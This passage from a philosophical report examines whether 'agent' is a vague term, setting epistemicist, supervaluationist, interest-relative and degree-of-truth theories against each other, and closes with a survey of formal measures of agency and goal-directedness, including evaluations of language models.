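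Some philosophers also think that understanding a vague word is enough to know that it has no hidden boundary. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just passed the threshold of old age. Epistemicists can reply by imagining that you bet, for each pair of neighbours in our row, that the boundary doesn't fall between them. You must lose one of these bets, because if you won them all, the row would never get from agents to non-agents. So it would be unwise to be certain about every pair. But this doesn't refute supervaluationists, who can agree that you lose one of the bets while denying that there is a particular bet you lose.

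Our feeling that there is no hidden boundary may be weaker evidence about "agent" than about "old". Weatherson, in *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, points out that people who understand "tall" or "bald" know what sort of facts matter, but that this isn't so for every vague word. We can understand "morally obligatory" without knowing what makes an act obligatory. Someone who thinks God decides how much we must give to charity may believe there is an exact amount, while someone with a different moral theory thinks the amount is vague, even though both understand the words. "Agent" is similar, since competent speakers disagree about whether metabolism or language matters. So a good theory of agency might reveal a sharp boundary nobody had suspected. We could then know where it was, whereas the boundary epistemicists believe in would stay hidden however good our theory became.

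### A boundary that moves

Graff agrees with Williamson that vague words have boundaries, and Williamson can explain why we can't find them. But Graff thinks neither his account nor Fine's explains why, wherever we look for a boundary, we feel so sure that it isn't there.

According to Graff, to be tall is to have *significantly* more height than is typical, and whether a difference is significant depends partly on our interests. If you spill a few grains while making coffee, it isn't worth replacing them, so the amounts before and after the spill are the same for your purposes, though not equal. Graff argues that when two things are the same for our present purposes, a vague word can't apply to one and not the other.

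This matters most when we compare things directly. Graff imagines an art collector who keeps red paintings in one room and orange ones in another. She is given a painted strip that runs gradually from red to orange and decides to cut it in two. If she cuts without thinking and hangs the halves in separate rooms, she can truthfully say that one is red and the other orange. But if she studies the strip to find the right place to cut, the colours on either side of any cut will look too similar to separate.

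Graff holds that the boundary is never between the two systems we are comparing. When we examine two neighbours in our row of systems, their similarity becomes obvious and it isn't worth distinguishing between them, so they fall on the same side of the boundary. On this view, we believe that a small loss can never turn an agent into a non-agent because this is true of every pair while we are considering it.

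Graff replies that we can't consider all the pairs at once, because there are too many. Critics of such psychological solutions answer that a sorites argument doesn't depend on anyone thinking about it. We could describe a series of systems too complicated for anyone to compare, and the puzzle would seem to be the same.

Graff doesn't discuss agency, but we can extend the idea to it. Hospital staff concerned about recurring infections might reasonably give persistence extra weight, while chess club members looking for a good opponent would care more about planning. With a threshold of 0.5, the bacterium could then be an agent for the hospital's purposes but not for the club's, and the reverse could be true of the chess program. There would be a fact about whether each system is an agent, but it would depend partly on the purposes of the people asking.

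On this view, our interests can affect whether a bacterium is an agent without changing what it can do. Similarly, a man may start to count as tall when basketball scouts lower their standards, even though he hasn't grown. The view is therefore consistent with the fact that bacteria were finding food long before anyone took an interest in them.

A more serious limitation is that Graff's theory is about adjectives. It applies easily to "agentic", which could mean having significantly more agency than is typical. Nouns are harder, as Graff admits. To explain "heap", we might have to say that a heap is arranged much as if someone had poured it out, which is why a supermarket's pyramid of soup cans isn't a heap. Somebody would have to work out a similar account of "agent".

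### Vagueness without amounts

We scored our systems to make the sharpenings easy to compare, but none of these theories requires agency to have a numerical amount. Under the earlier rule, an agent is anything with "enough" of the three features, where "enough" could mean two or all three. If each feature is simply present or absent, a system with exactly two is a borderline case.

All three answers are still possible. A supervaluationist will say that there is no fact about whether the system is an agent, because it counts as one on only one of the two admissible sharpenings of the word. An epistemicist will say that our use of the word makes one of the two sharpenings correct, though we can't tell which. And someone who extends Graff's approach to nouns can say that two features are enough for some purposes and not for others.

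Fine's examples of vague words include "game" and "chair", which, unlike "red", we don't understand by means of a sliding scale. Graff's theory of adjectives uses degrees on a scale, such as degrees of height. But the basic idea requires only that some differences matter to us and others don't, and we can often judge which ones matter without measuring anything.

Supervaluationists don't need to count the sharpenings. "The bacterium is an agent" holds on one of our original four, and it would still be neither true nor false overall if it held on two or three.

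## Are degrees of agency the same thing as degrees of truth?

Degree theories of vagueness seem to unite the claims that agency comes in degrees and that it has no sharp boundary. On these theories, truth ranges from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and "this is an agent" has an intermediate value when said of a borderline case. Even if "the bacterium is an agent" is true to degree 0.25, the bacterium need not have a quarter of full agency, because a degree of truth belongs to a sentence and an amount of agency belongs to a system. Either can change while the other stays the same.

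### Truth from 0 to 1

The best-known degree theories use *fuzzy logic*, which *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) describes as the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists. Things can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, and the truth of "the bacterium is an agent" is simply the degree to which the bacterium belongs to the set of agents. The values of longer sentences depend only on the values of their parts. Weatherson (2005), in *True, Truer, Truest*, sets out the most familiar rules:

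- "Not A" has a value of 1 minus the value of A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two values.
- "A or B" has the higher of the two values.
- "If A, then B" has a value of 1 if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, it falls short of 1 by however much less true B is than A.

For example, if A is 0.8 and B is 0.7, then "A and B" is 0.7, "A or B" is 0.8, and "if A, then B" is 0.9.

These rules give an attractive treatment of the sorites paradox. Suppose the truth of "this is an agent" falls evenly from 1 to 0 along our row of 10,000 systems from the person to the thermostat. It drops by about 0.0001 at each step, so "if system 4,127 is an agent, so is system 4,128" is about 0.9999 true. We find that sentence convincing because it is so nearly true, but over thousands of steps the small losses add up to a false conclusion. There is no point in the row where an agent is next to a complete non-agent.

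Weatherson points out that this explanation depends on the word "if". We could just as well build the paradox from premises like "it is not the case that system 5,000 is an agent and system 5,001 isn't". In the middle of the row, both halves of the "and" are about half true, so the whole premise is only about half true. Yet people find it at least as convincing as the "if" version. Weatherson prefers Fine's suggestion that we hear "is an agent" as "is definitely an agent". No system in the row is definitely an agent while its neighbour definitely isn't, so the premise as we hear it is true. This explanation doesn't require truth to come in degrees.

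Fuzzy logic also makes it harder to reason about borderline cases. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, discusses a popular definition on which an argument is valid only if its conclusion can't be less true than its least true premise. Suppose A is true to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.2, so that "if A, then B" is true to degree 0.7. B is then less true than either "A" or "if A, then B", so the rule that lets us infer B from those two premises, one of the most basic in reasoning, is invalid. We could instead require only that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion. That would make the rule valid, but we still wouldn't know what follows from premises that are only partly true.

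### Vagueness as closeness

Nicholas Smith thinks we can't understand vagueness at all without degrees of truth. The central idea of *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Smith 2008) is a definition of vagueness, which Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book, summarises roughly as follows:

> A word F is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for F, "this is F" is almost equally true of both.

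For "bald", what matters is how much hair someone has and where. For "agent", it might be flexibility, planning and persistence. "Scores above 0.3" isn't vague by this definition, because systems with scores of 0.299 and 0.301 are very similar, but it is false of the first and true of the second.

Our row of systems shows why the definition needs degrees of truth. Neighbouring systems are very similar, so if "agent" is vague, there can't be a big drop in truth between one system and the next. But "this system is an agent" is true of the first system and false of the last. If true and false are the only values, there must be a big drop somewhere, and adding a third value for borderline cases only replaces it with two smaller ones. Truth can fall gradually along the row only if there are many values in between.

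Epistemicists will reject the definition because they believe that vague words do have such drops. The definition does capture what most people find so hard to believe about a sharp boundary between systems 4,127 and 4,128. But it is less useful for combination vagueness, which arises when nothing settles how many features are enough. Suppose three features are relevant, and each is simply present or absent. No two systems that differ in these features are then *very* similar, so any word that depends only on these features passes Smith's test automatically. "Has enough of the three" passes, but so does "has at least two of the three", which is perfectly sharp. If agency is a family-resemblance concept built from a few all-or-nothing features, we can't use closeness to tell whether it is vague.

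### Do we need a second number?

Rosanna Keefe thinks degree theorists have confused two senses of "coming in degrees". "Tall" comes in degrees in the sense that people have different heights, and we already have numbers for those. Keefe (1998) argues in *Vagueness by numbers* that a further number for someone's "degree of tallness", which is supposed to capture the vagueness of "tall", only measures their height again.

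Applied to agency, the objection is that once a formal measure has given a bacterium a score, a degree of truth for "the bacterium is an agent" has nothing left to measure. If the degree of truth merely repeats the score, it measures how much agency the bacterium has, not whether it counts as an agent.

Smith replied in 2003 that height and degree of tallness are different quantities. We can test whether the same distinction applies to agency by averaging a system's scores for flexibility, planning and persistence. Suppose that any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, and that the degree of truth of "this is an agent" is the share of that range that the system's average score has passed. If people become stricter and the range moves up to 0.5 to 0.7, the sentence can become less true of a system whose score hasn't changed.

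| System | Amount of agency | Degree of truth (0.4 to 0.6) | Degree of truth (0.5 to 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bacterium | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Chess program | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Person | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

Degrees of agency and degrees of truth are different quantities, as Smith maintains. The thermostat has more agency than the brick, but "the thermostat is an agent" is no truer than "the brick is an agent". When people become stricter about what counts as an agent, the degree of truth of "the chess program is an agent" drops from 0.67 to 0.17, although the program plays exactly as well as before.

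Keefe could accept the table and still ask why we should call the second quantity truth. We calculated it from the amount of agency and the range of acceptable thresholds, and a supervaluationist can accept both without believing that truth comes in degrees. This objection seems fair to me. The example shows that the second number carries different information from the first, but not that a theory of vagueness has to include it. Someone who only wants to know how much agency a system has can ignore the last two columns.

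A statement can also be true to a degree when the property it describes doesn't come in amounts. If we cut one head off a two-headed man, a degree theorist might call "he has been decapitated" half true, even though decapitation isn't a quantity he could have half of.

### The trouble with "and"

The bacterium and the chess program each count as an agent on one of the four sharpenings from the last section, but never on the same one. Suppose we give "the bacterium is an agent" and "the chess program is an agent" a value of 0.25 each. By the fuzzy rule for "and", "both are agents" also gets 0.25, but it should get 0.

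We can't solve this by changing the rule for "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* covers a family of such rules. One adds the two values and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0, which gives "both are agents" the value we want. But it also gives 0 to "the bacterium is an agent and the bacterium is an agent", which repeats a sentence with a value of 0.25. Fine's pink and red blob raised the same problem for a third truth value, because any rule that uses only the values of the parts must give the two sentences the same value.

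Contradictions cause similar trouble. Timothy Williamson imagines someone gradually waking up. At some point "he is awake" is half true, so "he is not awake" is also half true. By the usual rule, "he is awake and he is not awake" is then half true too. Williamson asks how an explicit contradiction can be true to any degree above 0. Likewise, "the bacterium is an agent and the bacterium is not an agent" comes out 0.25 true.

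Smith has answered such objections more than once. In *Undead argument* (2017), Smith traces them to Fine and Kamp in the 1970s and complains that they keep returning after several rebuttals. As Williams explains, Smith also gives a new definition of validity, on which an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever its premises are more than 0.5 true. "A and not A" is never more than 0.5 true, so it is never a good premise, and "A or not A" is never less than 0.5 true, so we can always assert it. In ordinary logical languages, the arguments that are valid under this definition are exactly the classically valid ones.

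Williams doubts that this is enough. Smith also holds that someone who knows a sentence is half true should ideally be 50% confident in it. That person should then be 50% confident in some contradictions, even though they are inconsistent in Smith's own logic, and logic is supposed to rule out believing inconsistent things to any degree.

Ordinary speech provides some support for fuzzy logic, since people accept sentences like "it's not the case that I'm tall, but nor is it the case that I'm not tall", which are contradictions in classical logic. But Fine's suggestion also explains why people accept them. If we hear "tall" as "definitely tall", the speaker is only claiming to be a borderline case. I don't think such remarks do much to make a partly true contradiction more believable.

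### Degrees that behave like probabilities

Another way to assign degrees is to count sharpenings, as Kamp and Partee did for degrees of membership. Kamp had already proposed in 1975 that degrees of truth are probabilities, in a purely mathematical sense. The bacterium and the chess program still get 0.25 each, but "both are agents" gets 0 because it is true on none of the four sharpenings, and "at least one of them is an agent" gets 0.5 because it is true on two. Every contradiction gets 0. The values of the parts no longer determine the value of the whole, just as the chance of rain and the chance of wind don't determine the chance of both.

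Dorothy Edgington uses the same arithmetic but starts from *verities*, which are degrees of closeness to clear truth. Keefe gives the example of two borderline tall men, Tim and Tek, with Tim slightly taller. If we decided to count Tek as tall, we would have to count Tim as tall too, so the verity of "Tim is tall" *given* that Tek is tall is 1. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity of B given A. "Tek is tall and Tim is not" therefore gets 0, as it should. For our two systems, if we decide to count the bacterium as an agent, the only sharpening left excludes the chess program, so "both are agents" gets 0.25 × 0 = 0.

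Edgington can also treat the sorites argument as valid. In a valid argument, the conclusion can't fall short of 1 by more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. If the boundary is equally likely to be at each of the 9,999 steps in our row, each "if" premise falls short by 1/9,999, and together they fall short by exactly 1, which is just enough for the conclusion to be completely false. Similarly, in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, you can be nearly certain of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will.

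Keefe objects that we can state the paradox with the single general premise "if *any* system in the row is an agent, so is the next one". This premise has a verity of 0, because every sharpening puts the boundary somewhere in the row, so near-truth can't explain why it is convincing. Edgington replies that the version with thousands of separate premises is more basic. But as Keefe points out, our belief in the general premise doesn't come from checking its instances. We have never thought about most of them, and we accept each one because the difference seems too small to matter. I find this objection persuasive, and it also applies to Kamp's degrees.

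Edgington doesn't regard verities as new truth values, although *Verities and truth-values* criticises the arguments for that view. Decock and Douven (2017) say that Edgington also doesn't explain where verities come from. They suggest that verities derive from how our concepts relate to one another in a space of similarities, as in the experiments on blue and green. Extending this account to agency would require a map of the relevant similarities, which nobody has yet made.

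### Weighing the sharpenings

Counting treats every sharpening as equally good, but some may fit the meaning of "agent" better than others. *Supernumeration* (Simons 2010) combines supervaluation with numbers by introducing "degrees of candidature" and an "expected truth value". *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025) develops a similar idea in detail. It weights each sharpening by how admissible it is, with all the weights summing to 1, and then adds up the weights of the sharpenings on which a sentence is true.

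Suppose our four sharpenings, in their original order, have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The chess program is an agent only on the first and the bacterium only on the third, so "the chess program is an agent" is now true to degree 0.4 and "the bacterium is an agent" to degree 0.2. "At least one of them is an agent" is true to degree 0.6, and "both are agents" is still true to degree 0.

These numbers don't measure how much agency a system has. If we go back to equal weights and also admit a threshold of 0.4, there are six sharpenings, and the bacterium and the chess program are each agents on three of them. The degree of truth of "this is an agent" rises from 0.25 to 0.5 for each system, but neither has gained any ability to steer anything. An epistemicist can use the same arithmetic without believing in degrees of truth. Iacona and Iaquinto show that we can read the result as how credible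 a sentence is, given the sharpenings we reasonably believe to be admissible.

### Does "more" mean "truer"?

Defining "more of an agent" as "truer to call an agent" faces a problem that Williamson raises for any definition of this kind. If David is braver than Saul only when "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave", then David can't be braver than Saul when "Saul is brave" is completely true. But one person can be braver than another even when it is completely true that both are brave.

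Iacona and Iaquinto answer that the connection holds in only one direction. Plausibly, if "a is tall" is truer than "b is tall", then a is taller than b. The converse fails because a person of 2 metres is taller than a person of 1.99 metres, yet it is completely true that both are tall. This reply defends degrees of truth but makes them a poor measure of agency. A person presumably has more agency than a dog, but if both are clearly agents, it is completely true of each that it is an agent. A measure that gives all clear agents the same value would leave out most of the comparisons people want to make.

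Kamp wanted to explain comparisons through sharpenings, and Kennedy (2006), in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*, describes two ways to do this. We can compare degrees of truth, or we can say that x is more F than y if x is F on every sharpening on which y is F, and on some others as well. To distinguish between clear cases, Kamp also allowed sharpenings that move the line between clear and unclear cases.

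Kamp preferred the second method for words with several dimensions. Suppose Smith is much better at mathematics than Jones, but Jones is more quick-witted. Smith's large advantage in mathematics might make "Smith is clever" truer overall, without making it right to call Smith cleverer. The two methods also differ on our bacterium and chess program, which tie at 0.25 by degrees of truth. By the second method, neither is more of an agent, but they don't tie either, because each is an agent on a sharpening that excludes the other.

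Kennedy also notes that on Kamp's approach any vague word should allow comparisons, which is awkward for nouns like "table". Theories that start with a scale of amounts don't have this consequence. In *These degrees go to eleven*, Cintula, Grimau and colleagues (2022) defend a new fuzzy theory that they believe handles comparisons and precise gradable words as well as the scale-based theories do. If they are right, a single fuzzy theory can describe both amounts and borderline cases.

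### Can we always compare two sentences in truth?

Keefe's other main objection in 1998 was about measurement. We can measure height with numbers because, of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other. This requirement is called *connectedness*. Numbers satisfy it, so if degrees of truth are numbers, one of any two sentences must be at least as true as the other. Keefe denies that this holds for vague sentences.

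The requirement applies to all sentences, not just those about agents. If a man of 175 cm is borderline tall and a bacterium is a borderline agent, then "he is tall" must be truer than "the bacterium is an agent", less true, or exactly as true. It is hard to see what could make any of these correct. Even two sentences about agents can be hard to compare if one is about a system that plans better and the other is about a system that is more persistent.

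Some unrelated sentences do seem comparable in truth, which gives connectedness some support. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman imagined that France is only just a borderline hexagon, while George Washington falls just short of being clearly honest. It then seems truer that Washington is honest than that France is hexagonal. But a numerical scale requires every pair of sentences to be comparable, and being able to compare some unrelated pairs doesn't show that.

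Keefe also argues that fuzzy logicians can't treat their numbers as one convenient scale among many, because the rules for "not", "and" and "if" leave only one correct way of assigning them. We can state heights in centimetres or inches, and neither is more correct, but we can't change the scale for truth so freely. Suppose A and "not A" are both 0.5. If we squared every value, all sentences would stay in the same order, but A and "not A" would both be 0.25, and the rule for "not" requires them to add up to 1.

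### Why 0.25 and not 0.26?

The most common complaint about degree theories is that they are falsely precise. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the phrase "artificial precision" to Susan Haack's work in the 1970s. Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003) presents the objection that if there is no fact about whether "Kylie is happy" is true, there is also no fact about whether it is true to degree 0.314. Similarly, if our use of "agent" doesn't settle whether the bacterium is one, it seems unlikely to settle that "the bacterium is an agent" is exactly 0.25 true. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) calls this perhaps the main objection to applying degree-based logics to the paradox.

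The borderline cases also have exact boundaries, as they may also have on Fine's theory. A sentence's value either lies strictly between 0 and 1 or it doesn't, so there is a last system in the row that is completely an agent.

One objection to degrees of truth is that nothing determines the exact degree to which it is true that a robot is an agent. A measure of agency isn't open to the same objection just because it uses decimals. If agency means how many different obstacles a robot can get round in a test, there may be an exact answer, because we can count the obstacles, though we may doubt whether that is the right thing to measure.

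*Fuzzy Logic and Higher-Order Vagueness* (Smith 2011) surveys six replies. One is *fuzzy epistemicism*, on which each sentence has an exact degree of truth that we can't know. But people often turn to degree theories because they don't believe in hidden boundaries, and to accept this reply they would have to believe in thousands of hidden values. Another reply is to measure truth on an *ordinal* scale, where only the order of the values matters, as with first, second and third place in a race. That would remove the false precision, but it still requires connectedness, meaning that any two sentences can be compared in how true they are. And the usual rule for "if" depends on how far apart two values are, which can't be worked out from their order alone.

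A third reply is that the numbers belong to a model, and some features of a model don't represent anything. A globe represents the Earth well, although the Earth doesn't have a metal stand. This is sensible, but degree theorists then need to say which features of the numbers do represent something. If the order does, they need connectedness, and if the sizes of the gaps do, much of the precision returns.

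Smith prefers *fuzzy plurivaluationism*. On this view, our use of "agent" allows many acceptable interpretations, each of which gives every sentence an exact degree of truth. "The bacterium is an agent" might be true to degree 0.25 on one interpretation, 0.3 on another and 0.22 on a third, and none of these is the single correct degree.

The cloud may make the degrees unnecessary, because supervaluationists already have many ways of making "agent" exact, each with only two values, and they too can say that none is uniquely correct. Smith replies that each of these sharpenings has an abrupt drop from true to false between two very similar systems, whereas on each fuzzy interpretation the truth declines smoothly. Smith thinks vagueness is this smooth decline, and that the lack of one correct interpretation is a separate kind of unsettledness. So the case for adding degrees to the cloud depends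 on accepting the closeness definition. Someone who thinks "agent" is vague mainly because nobody has settled which features count has less reason to accept that definition, since the cloud alone describes that kind of vagueness well.

### Truer, but not by a number

Weatherson suggests keeping the idea that some sentences are truer than others but dropping numerical degrees of truth. On this view, a borderline sentence is truer than an obvious falsehood such as "0 = 1" and less true than an obvious truth such as "0 = 0". It needn't be truer or less true by any particular amount, and two borderline sentences needn't be comparable in truth.

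As a rough guide, one sentence is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening where the other is, and on at least one more, though Weatherson doesn't define "truer" this way. "The bacterium or the chess program is an agent" is truer than "the bacterium is an agent". That sentence is in turn truer than "the thermostat is an agent", which isn't true on any of our four sharpenings. But neither "the bacterium is an agent" nor "the chess program is an agent" is truer than the other.

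On this view, all contradictions are completely false, and classical logic still holds in full. The borderline cases don't need exact edges either, because whether one sentence is truer than another can itself be borderline.

Weatherson's view has drawbacks. Suppose one person is in the middle of the borderline cases of genius, and another falls just short of being a clear genius. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that "the first is a genius" then seems truer than "the second is not a genius", since the first sentence is about half true and the second is nearly false. Weatherson has to deny this and also reject Harman's comparison between France and Washington. Weatherson thinks these comparisons appeal to us only because we assume that degrees of truth fall on a single scale, as people assume about intelligence. That may be right about sentences in the middle of the range, but it is harder to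 believe when one sentence is nearly true and the other is nearly false.

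## What do formal measures of agency put a number on?

The agency scores so far in this report were invented. Researchers have built real measures, mostly for AI systems, but they measure quite different things. A mouse that goes towards the cheese three times out of four scores 0.13 on one measure and either 0.5 or 1 on another, depending on how good its sense of smell is. Anyone calculating such a score must first decide which goal to look for and which behaviour to count, and critics think these decisions undermine the whole project.

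### The probability that something is an agent

Much of this work starts from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We predict some things best by using physics, which he calls the physical stance, and others by asking what a rational being with certain beliefs and desires would do, which he calls the intentional stance. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics does better. But the network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and it is much simpler to say that it wants to win.

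Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does. The observer then works out how likely that record would be if the system were a *device*, which follows rules linking inputs to outputs, and how likely it would be if the system were an agent pursuing a goal. Averaging over many possible devices and many possible goals gives two likelihoods, M(device) and M(agent). If the observer starts out thinking that both are equally probable, then by Bayes' rule:

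> P(agent) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

Orseau and his co-authors calculated the probability that a yellow triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons was an agent rather than a device. They assumed that a device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion different sets of rules. They assumed that an agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was a few in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.

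These odds measure how confident we can be that the triangle was an agent, not how much agency it had. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds that it was an agent were then nearly 100,000 to 1, about a hundred times higher than for the triangle that made no mistakes. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was strong evidence that the triangle had a goal.

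The scale has no natural zero either. A triangle that moved at random still had an 8% probability of being an agent. A score of 0.5 means there is no evidence either way, not that something is half an agent, and a thermostat might stay close to that score. "If it's too cold, switch on the heater" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions, and if they also predict the thermostat's behavior equally well, watching it for longer won't favor either one.

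The observer must first choose which devices and goals are possible and how probable each is, and these choices can reverse the result. In one run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. It was almost certainly an agent if agents could change goals partway, but looked more like a device if they had to stick to one goal.

### A test without a number

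Watching what a system does may not be enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and its behaviour would be ideal for stopping the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) say that the rock isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

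One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. The test then has two parts:

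1. Put the cheese on the left most of the time, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. See whether it starts choosing left.
2. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and let it learn this too. See whether it stops responding to changes in where the cheese is.

If both answers are yes, the mouse chose to go right because of what this would achieve. The full procedure runs checks like these on every variable and produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are goals. It doesn't produce a score, so a mouse that would adapt only slightly counts as just as much an agent as one that would adapt very well.

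To run the procedure, a researcher has to choose the variables and be able to change how each depends on the others, and the system has to be able to learn about those changes. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram will be correct under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available to them, an assumption that few real mice meet.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

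MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go back to Dennett's idea but use it to define a quantity. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a mouse that can go towards the cheese or away from it, the method is:

1. Choose the decision to examine (which way the mouse goes) and a candidate goal (getting the cheese).
2. For each level of success that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
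3. Of these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Score its predictions, and subtract the score that pure guessing would get.

In symbols:

> MEG = max over π\* of the expected value of Σ [ln π\*(D) − ln(1/n)]

Here π\* is any of the policies from step 2, and π\*(D) is the probability it gives to the mouse's actual decision, given what the mouse can observe. The number of options is n, and the sum covers all the mouse's decisions. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*, a unit of information like the bit.

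When there is one decision with two options, the policy that predicts best has the same success rate as the mouse. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the formula becomes:

> MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 75% of the time, this is 0.75 × (−0.288) + 0.25 × (−1.386) + 0.693, or about 0.13.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
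|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A score of zero means the mouse chooses at random, or that nothing it does affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse that always runs away gets the top score, because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as that of the mouse that always finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to anything that does worse than chance.

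The figures are not amounts of agency. A success rate of 75% is halfway between chance and perfection, but it earns less than a fifth of the maximum score. The maximum also rises with the number of decisions, so a mouse that makes ten perfect two-way choices in a longer maze scores 6.9 nats, ten times as much as a mouse that makes one. The longer maze gives us ten times as much opportunity to see that the mouse is after the cheese, but it doesn't make the mouse ten times as much of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small simulated world with a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the score for reaching it fell, even though the policy was still the best possible, because a bigger target is easier to hit by accident.

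So MEG measures evidence, like the probability for the yellow triangle, but its scale has a true zero. It is most informative for comparing two systems that face the same decisions and are assessed against the same candidate goal.

### Ability and effort

How well a system does depends on its abilities as well as on how hard it tries. A weak chess player who concentrates may still lose to a strong one who is half asleep. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue a given goal:

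> GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result)

A score of 0 means doing no better than chance, and 1 means making full use of one's abilities. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated those abilities.

Unlike MEG, this score depends on how well the mouse could do. Suppose it finds the cheese 75% of the time. If it could find the cheese every time, it scores (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If its sense of smell is right only 75% of the time, it is already doing its best and scores 1. Its MEG is 0.13 nats in both cases.

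Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of blocks. In one task, a model had to pick two blocks out of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. To find out how well the model measured, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated, 10,000 times, which tower it would build if it made errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions during the building.

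Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to 1.

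The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. But the researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now old, and in a single simulated world. They also had to assume a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model put equally little effort into both, the tests would underestimate its ability and its score would be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a company has trained a model to keep its answers short, the model may take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

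In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids of between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares. They measured the share of its steps that were among the best available. This share fell as the grids got bigger and had more walls, so it partly reflects ability as well as goal-directedness. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the task equally hard, made no significant difference.

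They then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Those moves are errors relative to the goal of reaching the square, but signs of a weak pull relative to the goal of collecting keys. Measuring only how well the model headed for the square would show a slight drop in accuracy but not its cause.

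### Levels on a rubric

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including memory over time, social behaviour and forming goals. Level 0 is for systems that do nothing without direct input, level 3 for those that adapt to their situation, and level 5 for those that set and revise their own goals. Instead of using a formula, the rater compares the evidence with a written test for each level and picks the highest level that the system reaches. Each system gets one set of ratings for when it is working for a user and another for when it is idle.

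The programming assistant Claude Code, for example, scored 3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 2 and 3 while working, an average of 2.29. When idle, it averaged only 0.57 and acted only on schedules that users had set up. To reach level 4 when idle, a system must still act after the rater has removed every prompt, schedule and outside event.

These ratings are labels for descriptions, like hotel stars. Anyone who applies MacDermott's definition to the mouse's behaviour and a given candidate goal will get 0.13, and the difference between 0.13 and 0.19 is a definite amount in nats. The difference between level 3 and level 4 has no comparable unit. If one system is rated 4 and 0 on two dimensions and another is rated 2 and 2, both average 2, but the average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 0 to 1. Presgraves accepts that nobody has shown the steps to be equal, and regards the separate ratings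 as more meaningful than the average. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, likewise list separate tests for each of five dimensions.

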